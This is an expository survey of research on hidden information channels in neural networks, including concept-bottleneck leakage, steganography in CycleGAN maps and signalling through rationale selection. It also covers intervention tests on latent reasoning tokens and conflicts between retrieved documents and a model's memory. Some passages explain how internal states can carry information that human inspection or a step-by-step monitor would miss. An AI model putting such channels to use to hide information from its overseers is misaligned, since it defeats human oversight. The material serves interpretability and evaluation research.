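Suppose there are ten equally common species, numbered 0 to 9, and half the birds of each species have black wings. Wing color then gives no information about species, so a classifier given only the true concept is right 10% of the time. Now suppose the encoder gives black-winged birds a score of about 0.9 and other birds about 0.1, and puts the species number in the third decimal. A black-winged bird of species 3 gets 0.903, and one of species 7 gets 0.907. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but a classifier that uses the third decimal can identify every species.

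The concept loss is almost the same for both scores, since $-\ln 0.903$ is 0.102 and $-\ln 0.907$ is 0.098. The third decimal carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, while a yes-or-no concept can carry at most one. If a user correctly confirms that the bird has black wings by setting the score to 1.000, the third decimal becomes 0, and the prediction gets worse because the classifier outputs "species 0" for every bird.

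Real leaks are less orderly than a code written in individual decimals, which a simple classifier could not read. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on two yes-or-no concepts, with a label that was "yes" if at least one concept was present. The scores for the first concept formed clusters that depended on the label and on the second concept. When training gave little weight to concept errors ($\lambda=0.01$), these scores were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

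### Measuring two kinds of leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish concepts-task leakage, in which a score reveals more about the label than the true concept does, from interconcept leakage, in which it reveals more about other concepts. Some overlap between concepts is natural, since birds with black wings often have black tails, so only the excess counts as leakage. For concept $i$ with score $\hat c_i$, they define the concepts-task score as

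$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the third-decimal example this is 1, the highest possible value. The interconcept score makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts. Interconcept leakage can help a model by providing a backup when it gets one of the concepts wrong.

Measuring accuracy can miss both kinds of leakage. In one experiment, two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes predicted every concept and label correctly. The researchers then replaced the models' concept scores with the true concept values. One model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had relied on information that the true values do not contain. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

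Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The replacement is itself a useful test, since a large shortfall in an ordinary bottleneck reveals leakage, but a good result does not rule it out.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the information about the label that the scores add to all the true concepts together:

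$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. In principle, this also catches information that appears only when several scores are combined, which a measure that takes one concept at a time would miss. But the result depends on the classifiers, because if there is a leak, a classifier that is too weak will miss it. In a few of their simulations the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

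Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the list of concepts and measured how much the concept scores still revealed about those properties. In one set of 3D scenes, the scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. Leakage therefore doesn't require a reward for keeping the extra information, since a network may keep it because nothing in training removes it.

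### Remedies and what they cost

Binary scores are the simplest remedy, because they have no decimal places to carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues treat models with binary scores and independent training as free of leakage by construction, and their leakage measures were close to zero for such models. Binary scores alone are less reliable. Makonnen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that they still leak, though less. A standard set of bird photographs has 112 concepts, so binary scores could carry up to 112 bits, while identifying one of its 200 species takes fewer than 8. If the label influences the encoder's training, a pattern of wrong scores on unimportant concepts could indicate the species.

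Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty for the missing condition. They fix a target for each concept value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. If $f(x)$ is the score before noise and $g(c)$ the target, the penalty is proportional to

$$\left(f(x)-g(c)\right)^2$$

This pulls all black-winged birds toward the same score, and the noise drowns small differences such as those in the third decimal.

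The table compares an ordinary bottleneck, one with binary concepts and one with a strong penalty. "Leakage" is the percentage by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the omitted, task-related properties, beyond what the concepts explain. "Accuracy" is the percentage of correct labels.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, penalty |
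|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (3D scenes) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

In the first two datasets, the task is to recognise an object's shape, and the listed concepts contain little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy therefore came mostly from leakage. On the photographs, where the concepts are more informative, the remedies lowered accuracy by only a few points. The penalty hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that completely removing leakage from varied images remains difficult.

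A weaker penalty on Shapes3D reduced the measured leakage to 2.5% but left accuracy at 100%, far above the roughly 30% that the concepts seem to allow. The leakage measure covered only the colours of the floor and wall, and information about the shape must still have been getting through. Low leakage for a few chosen properties therefore does not show that a channel is closed.

Designers can also restrict which concepts each label may depend on. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on pictures of clothing with eight concepts, including "tops" and "shoes". The concepts can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so a classifier given the true concepts is right only 60% of the time. Without the restriction, a bottleneck model reached 90%, more than the concepts should allow. A hard mask that let "T-shirt" depend only on "tops"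 reduced accuracy to 57%.

The mask guarantees that the "shoes" score can't help identify a T-shirt, but it doesn't limit what the "tops" score contains. A classifier could in principle tell three garments apart by whether their "tops" scores are low, medium or high. An accuracy of 57% is evidence that this did not happen to any great extent, but it doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because the measure counts only accuracy above 60%.

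### An argument for keeping some leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* challenged the goal of removing all leakage. Concept lists are rarely complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles.

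Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The rest of the representation, $R$, must supply the information about the label that the concepts lack:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

The part that a user changes when correcting a concept must also contain the information that the concept itself contributes. Otherwise the correction could have no effect or damage something else.

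The proposed training method adds a loss term equal to the label loss the model would have if a user had set every concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term achieves the first condition, assuming that correcting a concept already affects only that concept's own part. The claim that training also produces this separation is a hypothesis based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

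The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed units, trained with the new term, identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and correcting those predictions improved its accuracy further. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the model and the bottleneck shared 4.3 of these inputs, almost as many as two training runs of the bottleneck shared (4.5). Without the new term, the model shared 2.0 with the bottleneck.

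This is good evidence that a leaky model can remain accurate and correctable. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions, because many small weights on 500 unnamed units can together outweigh five large ones. The gain of 25 points also had to come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. Such a model can't explain why the bird belongs to its species, but its answer depends only on the listed concepts, so someone who needs to know what can influence the output has reason to prefer it.

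Leakage can also explain why corrections improve predictions. Concept embedding models represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, one of them the bird photographs, the correct vector contained more information about the label than the other. On those datasets, a correction improves the prediction partly because it selects the vector with more leaked information.

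### Text classifiers that see only selected words

Earlier research had found similar channels in very different systems. From 2016 on, some designers split text classifiers into a selector, which picks a few words, and a classifier, which sees only those words. Many researchers treated the selected words as the explanation for the prediction.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how this can fail. Suppose the selector contains a hidden classifier that reads the whole film review. The selector passes on the first word if the hidden classifier judges the review positive, and the first two words if it judges the review negative. The visible classifier can then match the hidden one's accuracy by counting words, even when the selected words are just "The" or "The film".

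A less obvious version selects the three most positive words after a positive verdict and the three most negative after a negative one, which looks like sensible evidence to a reader. In 2019 Yu and colleagues proposed training the selector to include all the relevant words, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it could include them all and still send its signal through the first one or two.

They also tested two trained models on film reviews by replacing one word with a near-synonym. When the prediction stayed the same, the selection still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. In the first model, 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who had seen ten examples then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, which is close to what guessing would produce.

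People would therefore have trouble noticing a signal in the selection, but the experiments don't show that these models used one. Zheng and colleagues did not propose a fix, but they called for stricter evaluation of such models.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In one application, a network $F$ turns aerial photographs into maps and a network $G$ turns maps into photographs. The loss rewards realistic outputs and includes a reconstruction rule that requires $G(F(x))$ to be close to the original photograph $x$. The designers hoped this rule would make the map represent what is in the photograph.

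It should be impossible to reconstruct a photograph perfectly from a map, because photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can fit the same map. Yet Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) that the network reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. When they increased the map's local contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked uniform.

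They then altered the map to find where the information was stored. Fine-grained noise of about 1% of the brightness range changed the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did. Noise that varied more smoothly across the map had little effect, so the information was in faint detail at the scale of single pixels. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

Training both networks together had made $G$ extremely sensitive to tiny changes. Chu and colleagues could start from almost any map and, with changes too small to see, make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. To fix this, they proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, beside the three for colour, to hold the information that the map can't show. This would reduce the need to hide the information, but $G$ could still receive it. Adding noise during training would block the faint signal they found,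 though the networks might learn a more robust one.

### Position from the edge of an image

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so designers long assumed that it could recognise an object but not tell where it was. At the edge, however, part of the filter extends past the image. Designers usually fill this gap with zeros, a method called zero padding.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show how the image border can reveal position to a convolutional network. Their example is a filter that copies every pixel one place to the left. A bright pixel at the left edge moves out of the image, while one at the right edge stays inside. If the network then takes the maximum over the whole image, it gets 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

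To test whether networks exploit this, they used small pictures of a red block and a green block. The network had to learn which colour was on the left. In the training pictures, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Treatment of the edge | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
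|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding (the opposite edge continues the image) | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full convolution | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With zero padding, the network had learned mostly where the blocks were in the image rather than which was on the left. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every part of the filter to pass over every pixel, and keeps the outputs that fall outside the image. In the one-pixel example, the maximum is then 1 in both cases. Circular padding also removes the advantage of position, but it can create false neighbours.

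The effect reaches far into the image. A medium-sized network could still tell top left from bottom right when the object was 128 pixels from the nearest edge. In a standard 224-pixel image, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge. Full convolution made one large network 15% slower to train. It raised that network's accuracy on photographs from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per class, but made little difference with the full training set.

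Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) report in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network without padding cannot encode position, which seems to contradict the first row of the table. The teams probably got different results because they measured different things. Islam and colleagues tried to read the position of each point from the network's internal values at that point. Without padding, those values depend only on the surrounding patch of image, so they don't show where the patch is. But some parts of a filter never pass over pixels near the edge, and a summary of the whole image can reveal which responses are missing.

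They also found that the channel isn't always harmful. Position information can help a network outline objects in a scene, where the sky is usually at the top, but can hurt when the task is to recognise textures. A causal mask similarly gives a language model information about position.

### SoLU and the normalisation after it

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried to make the individual neurons of language models easier to interpret. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that each neuron responds to a mixture. The team introduced an activation function called SoLU (softmax linear unit), which discourages this by making neurons compete:

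$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature activates only one of them, with the values (4, 0, 0, 0), the 4 falls only to 3.79. If a weaker feature is spread over two neurons, with the values (1, 1, 0, 0), each 1 falls to 0.37. The largest value in the first case goes from four times the largest in the second to about ten times.

SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so the team followed it with a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's values to a standard spread. This restored performance but also amplified what SoLU had suppressed. In the example, the largest values become 1.73 and 1.00, so the spread-out feature is again more than half as strong as the other.

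More neurons appeared interpretable in blind tests, but the team concluded that SoLU might be making some features clearer while hiding others in small values that are even harder to interpret. Many researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders to search for features in a trained model's activity. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they accept mixing as unavoidable and try to locate the information instead of eliminating the mixture.

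### Closing a channel or moving it

In most of these systems, a later part of the network could do its job better with information that the designers had tried to exclude, and the structure in between had spare capacity to carry it. The usual checks covered only the intended content, where nothing seemed wrong. The concepts were accurate, the selected words would have looked sensible, and the map looked normal.

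Full convolution closed the channel it was meant to close, because it removed the difference between the edge and the rest of the image. Binary concepts with independent training work similarly, because the label does not influence the encoder and the score cannot carry fine detail. The information penalty closed the channel on simple images but only narrowed it on photographs.

Other repairs moved the information to a different channel. In concept embedding models, stronger training on the concepts removed leakage from the concept probabilities, but Parisini and colleagues found that interconcept leakage increased in the vectors that the classifier takes as input. Checking only the probabilities would have missed this. Similarly, the normalisation after SoLU restored a path that the activation function had narrowed.

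Information that the concepts miss can still be useful if it ends up somewhere designers can control. Kalampalikis and colleagues gave their clothing model a side channel for this information, and accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. During training they switched the channel off at random so that the classifier also learned to rely on the concepts. Users can switch it off too, to see what the model would predict without it. When the channel was switched off too rarely in training, it dominated the predictions, and correcting concepts had less effect.

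The most direct way to check a repair is to compare the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the intended content alone. If the model's accuracy is higher, a channel is still open, even if nobody has found it. For most real tasks this maximum is unknown. Researchers can estimate it by training a classifier on the true concepts, but the estimate will be too low if the classifier is too simple for the task.

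## Experiments that overwrite a model's intermediate steps

Leak tests show what information a channel carries, but not whether the model uses it. To test whether the output depends on an internal value, researchers overwrite that value in a trained model and run the rest of the computation as usual.

Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 3 + 4, and one of its internal steps seems to hold the product, 51. Researchers overwrite this step with the vector that normally stands for 60. If the model now answers 64, it uses the step as expected. If it still answers 55, it didn't need the step for this problem. If it produces nonsense, the result is ambiguous, because the unfamiliar vector may simply have disrupted a later step. A drop in accuracy in a replacement test without retraining is ambiguous for the same reason.

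An unchanged answer is easier to interpret than a changed one. If even one replacement for a model's intermediate steps carries no relevant information and leaves accuracy unchanged, the original content was not necessary for that accuracy.

### How models produce latent tokens and learn to use them

Researchers have used this method extensively on latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its final vector back in as its next input instead of writing a word. A start marker switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12, an end marker switches it back to text.

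In visual reasoning, designers hope that these latent tokens will work like mental images. If the question is about a small sign in a street photograph, the training data might include a helper image that shows only the sign. A vision encoder turns the helper image into a few target vectors. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},z,x)+\gamma\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k,z_k^*)$$

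Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ text tokens, and $z$ stands for the latent tokens that the model reads. The first part rewards the right text. The second part penalizes the distance $\ell$ between each of the $K$ latent tokens the model produces, $\hat z_k$, and its target, $z_k^*$, with weight $\gamma$. Neither part requires the text to depend on the latent tokens, so a model could produce a perfect vector for the sign and still read the sign directly from the photograph.

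Many designs let the model read the targets during this stage of training, so it doesn't have to rely on its own latent tokens until later. A second stage usually drops the second part of the loss and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

### Four visual reasoning models

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models in May 2026: ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet. They replaced the latent tokens in four ways:

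- **Unrelated crop:** vectors made from part of a different image, which look normal to the model but contain nothing relevant.
- **Zeros:** vectors that contain only zeros.
- **Noise:** random numbers.
- **Skipping:** the end marker directly after the start marker, which also removes the extra computation.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on VisCoT, a set of questions about images in which annotators have marked the relevant region. Of the four models, all but ILVR were trained mainly on VisCoT. The last column gives the results when the model reads the target vectors instead of its own.

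| Model | Own latent tokens | Unrelated crop | Noise | Zeros | Skipping | Target vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, after | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet, after | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

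LanteRn scores 83% after reinforcement learning and 82% under every replacement of its latent tokens. LVR does better without any latent tokens. Replacing the models' own latent tokens with the target vectors brings little or no improvement, so the tokens' poor quality can't be the only reason they make so little difference.

The largest exception is Monet before reinforcement learning, which falls to 41% when zeros replace its latent tokens. It scores 75% with an unrelated crop and 78% with no latent tokens, so the zeros must have disrupted the model rather than deprived it of something it needed. On GQA, another set of questions about images, the same version of Monet scores 70% both normally and with an unrelated crop, but between 33% and 42% with noise, zeros or skipping. Its score there depends on having vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, but not on which image they came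 from.

ILVR scored 2 to 3 points lower on VisCoT when its latent tokens were replaced with zeros or skipped, which is more than chance would explain, but it scored slightly higher with the unrelated crop. Viveiros and colleagues compared six model versions on three benchmarks. In each of the 18 cases, at least one of the four replacements did not significantly lower the model's score. Two of the benchmarks had fewer than 300 questions, so the tests could have missed small effects there.

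An earlier experiment supported the same conclusion. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set all of Monet's latent tokens to the same vector, and accuracy on three benchmarks changed by a point or less. They also asked Monet 30 multiple-choice questions about the image regions that its latent tokens were supposed to depict. Monet got 77% right when given the image, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

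### Two experiments that make latent tokens necessary

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the training data caused this. A crop of a photograph contains no information that the photograph lacks, so a model can ignore the crop without losing accuracy, much as a strong decoder can ignore a redundant code in posterior collapse. To test this, they trained one version of LanteRn on crops and another on meaningless placeholders. Both scored 79%, even though the version trained on crops had access to the target vectors during the test.

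They then covered the relevant region in each training image but still made the target vectors from the uncovered crop. The model could now get the missing information only through the latent tokens. It scored 75% with the target vectors, 61% with an unrelated crop, and 59% with noise or zeros. A version trained with placeholders also scored 59%. The architecture and the loss were the same as before, so covering the region was enough to make the model use the latent tokens it had previously ignored.

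A covered image is artificial, because no one could answer the question from it alone. The second experiment therefore used puzzles solvable from the visible image alone. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy. The model has to apply the same rotation to a third shape and choose the result from four options. The helper image shows the rotation. The researchers trained LanteRn on 4,000 puzzles and tested it on 400.

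| What the model reads | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Target vectors | 0.86 |
| Its own latent tokens | 0.33 |
| Vectors from another puzzle's helper image | 0.30 |
| Noise | 0.26 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |
| Placeholders, in a model trained with them | 0.34 |
| Guessing | 0.25 |

The model had learned to depend on the latent tokens, but the ones it produced were no better than placeholders. They were almost the same for every puzzle, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For each puzzle, the team ranked all the target vectors by their similarity to the model's latent tokens. The correct target was among the top ten only 2.2% of the time, about as often as by chance.

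The helper image also nearly reveals the answer. In the team's sample puzzle, it appears to be the third shape already turned by the correct angle. The score of 0.86 therefore shows that the model can read such a picture from a few vectors, which is easier than working out the rotation.

### Latent steps in language models

Coconut, a method for text models, gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones during training. It has no target vectors for the latent steps, so the loss is computed only on text. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues swapped latent tokens between questions in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with its own latent tokens and 61.0% with those from other questions. Swapping written reasoning steps instead lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.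 The other three models lost between 38 and 50 points with swapped text and at most 3.4 with swapped latent tokens.

The swap still changed 17.9% of Llama 3's answers in latent mode, so the latent tokens had some influence, but the changes corrected answers about as often as they introduced errors. The models had learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles, and many MMLU questions may require little reasoning of that kind.

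The task seems to matter. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained small models separately on logic puzzles and on arithmetic problems, then removed their latent steps during the test. CODI, another method in the table, trains latent reasoning to imitate a model that reasons in text. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Logic, with latent steps | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with latent steps | Arithmetic, without |
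|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Fixed learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Ordinary Coconut's performance on arithmetic collapses when its latent steps are removed, but the version trained with mixed stages performs better without them. During training, that version sometimes returned to other stages, including ones with more written reasoning, so it may write out its working when it has no latent steps. If so, ordinary Coconut's collapse could partly reflect a lack of practice at answering without latent steps.

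Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this possibility more directly by training models on identical data to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. On logic puzzles, latent reasoning was never more than 0.3 points better than answering immediately. Even on arithmetic, it improved only one of the four models by more than a point. The advantage earlier research reported on logic puzzles therefore probably came from the training data, which included worked solutions.

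When models do need latent steps, the steps often contain recognisable reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models got right. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found that a small model solves three-step problems by storing the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six latent vectors. But decoding alone can mislead. Aswal and colleagues also found supposed signs of latent reasoning in models without the feedback loop, including a pattern that earlier researchers had interpreted as a search through several options at once.

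Changing single steps also shows that some of their content matters. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent step at a time to zero. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% of answers to arithmetic problems, but usually less than 10% of answers to commonsense questions. In written reasoning, a change to one step mainly affected the next, but in latent reasoning it often affected much later steps directly. A monitor that followed the latent steps in order could therefore miss important connections between distant steps.

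Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, made small changes to an early latent vector to push the model toward a particular answer. These changed 21% to 24% of answers, while removing every latent vector changed only 10.7%. A model can therefore respond to its latent steps even if it can usually do without them. Because the changes were targeted, the result shows how much influence the vectors can have, rather than how much they normally have. Moving a whole latent sequence from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, whereas moving written steps changed 95%.

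### When a model needs the form but not the content

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) compared two systems that turn pictures of worked solutions into latent tokens. One uses continuous vectors, and the other chooses from a fixed list of codes. The continuous system solved 43% of the problems. When the researchers removed its latent tokens or replaced them with random vectors, it solved 1%. It solved 42% with latent tokens from another problem and 43% with the same tokens for every problem.

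This system needed only something of the right form in place of its latent tokens, as Monet did on GQA. Testing removal alone would have wrongly suggested that the tokens contained the reasoning. The system with discrete codes solved between 51% and 53% of problems whatever the researchers did to its latent tokens. A decoder could recover reasoning steps from its codes, but the answer didn't depend on them.

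*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports that keeping only the markers around the latent tokens preserved 78% to 100% of the improvement from latent visual reasoning in several settings. *UniVLR* (2026) is a partial counterexample. Zeroing that model's latent states lowered its score on one benchmark from 58.8 to 53.2, and replacing all the other states with the first lowered its score on another from 78.8 to 73.0. The second result is more informative because the repeated state is at least one the model produced itself.

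Wei and colleagues responded by training their latent tokens with a separate reader that must produce the answer without access to the question. All information about the problem then has to pass through the latent tokens, much as it did when Viveiros and colleagues covered part of the image. With 32 latent tokens, a version of Wei and colleagues' system solved 63.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 37.8% for the earlier continuous system.

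### Overrides in a modular network

Interventions can also test how the modules of a network communicate. SyncNet, which Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) introduced in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* in November 2026, gives each module a content vector and a phase, a vector of length one that changes as the network runs. Module $k$ receives

$$r_k=\frac1M\sum_{j\neq k}m_j\,\langle z_j,z_k\rangle$$

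where $m_j$ is the message from module $j$, $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the two phases, and $M$ is the number of other modules. If the phases point the same way, the message arrives at full strength. If they are at right angles, it doesn't arrive at all.

The researchers tested SyncNet on yes-or-no questions about where objects are in an image, using pairs of objects that never appeared together in training. It answered 72.9% correctly. When they froze the phases partway through or made them all identical, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, so the trained network relied on phases that change over time. Exchanging phases between modules lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, but exchanging phases together with content lowered it by 23.2, so the modules had specialised.

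But networks that the team trained from scratch to route messages by content instead of phase scored between 70.2% and 72.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. A network could therefore learn the task without phases, even though overriding them showed that this network depended on them.

### Backup paths and unnatural values

If the answer stays the same after a value is overwritten, the model didn't need that value, but it may still have been using it, since another part of the network may take over once the value is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups among attention heads. It first removes the main heads, then also prevents a possible backup head from adjusting to their removal. If the model's score is 8 after the first step and 5 after the second, the backup head had restored 3 points.

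A component that looks like a backup may have been active all along. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of what the first one adds, so together they add 2. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2 and the neuron seems less important than it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this pattern in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed the signal from the main neurons roughly in proportion to its strength.

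Replacing a value can also exaggerate how much a model depends on it. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so that the neutral value is 4. Replacing the neuron's value with zero puts it 4 below neutral, while a false statement puts it only 2 below. Zero is therefore twice as strong a signal of "false" as a false statement produces. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues recommend treating every replacement as a dose and measuring its size.

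Even combining two normal states can create an abnormal one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a network whose normal states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a state can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It can also activate a path the network doesn't normally use, and the output may then seem to confirm the researchers' hypothesis for the wrong reason.

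Replacing a whole set of latent tokens with the set from another problem avoids much of this difficulty, because the model produced the replacement itself. The result still applies only to the kind of problem tested. Coconut's latent steps made almost no difference on logic puzzles, but it lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic without them. A designer who tested only the puzzles would have wrongly concluded that Coconut doesn't need its latent steps.

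## Experiments that set documents and tool results against the model's own belief

Designers supply documents and tool results from outside the model, unlike latent tokens, because the knowledge stored in a model's parameters is incomplete and goes out of date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. In tool use, the model writes a request, such as a search query or a short program, and another system returns the result as text. An agent is a model that uses tools repeatedly to complete a task.

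In both cases the model simply receives more tokens, usually with a role tag, so it can always ignore them.

A model should sometimes trust its own belief over a document it is given. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) recounts that in May 2024 a search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day, because its language model had repeated a joke from a forum and a satirical article.

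### How a conflict test works

If a document agrees with the model's memory, the answer does not reveal which one the model used. A conflict test makes them disagree:

1. Researchers ask a question without any document, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. They keep the question if the model reliably gives the right answer, Laika.
2. They take a passage that contains the answer and replace "Laika" with "Albert II", a monkey that flew on an earlier rocket.
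3. They check that the new answer is of the right type and plausible, and that nothing else in the passage gives the old answer away.
4. They ask again with the edited passage. "Albert II" counts for the document, "Laika" for memory, and anything else for neither.

In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) prepared two sets of 8,000 questions roughly as follows. They kept questions on which models had strong prior answers, had GPT-4 rewrite the part of each passage that contained the answer, and checked the results by hand.

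The first step matters because a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to follow the document. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, therefore report two figures. The adoption rate is how often false information from a tool ends up in the final answer. The override rate is the same rate, limited to questions the model answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

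### A simple model of the competition

One can picture the outcome as a contest between two scores, $c$ for the document's answer and $m$ for the remembered one:

$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{the document's} & \text{if } c>m\\ \text{the remembered one} & \text{if } m>c\end{cases}$$

Suppose an ordinary passage has a context score of 4, and the model gives whichever answer scores higher. It answers from memory if the fact is famous and has a memory score of 5, but follows the passage if the fact is obscure and has a score of 2. An instruction to use only the document might add 3 to the context score, and the model would then follow the passage in both cases. Editing the passage to make an absurd claim might lower the context score to 1, and the model would then answer from memory in both cases. If the model instead samples its answer from a softmax over the two scores, it picks an answer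 that leads by one point 73% of the time.

The two scores are only an illustration, since a language model doesn't store them. Researchers have found some attention heads that promote the context and others that promote memory, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that these heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. The illustration still helps sort experiments, because most of them change one score and hold the other fixed.

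### How often models follow a false document

In 2021 Longpre and colleagues introduced entity substitution, which replaces the name that answers a question in a passage with another name. The seven models they tested kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to coherence, because a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original. The two earlier studies also tested different generations of models, so coherence may not be the whole reason.

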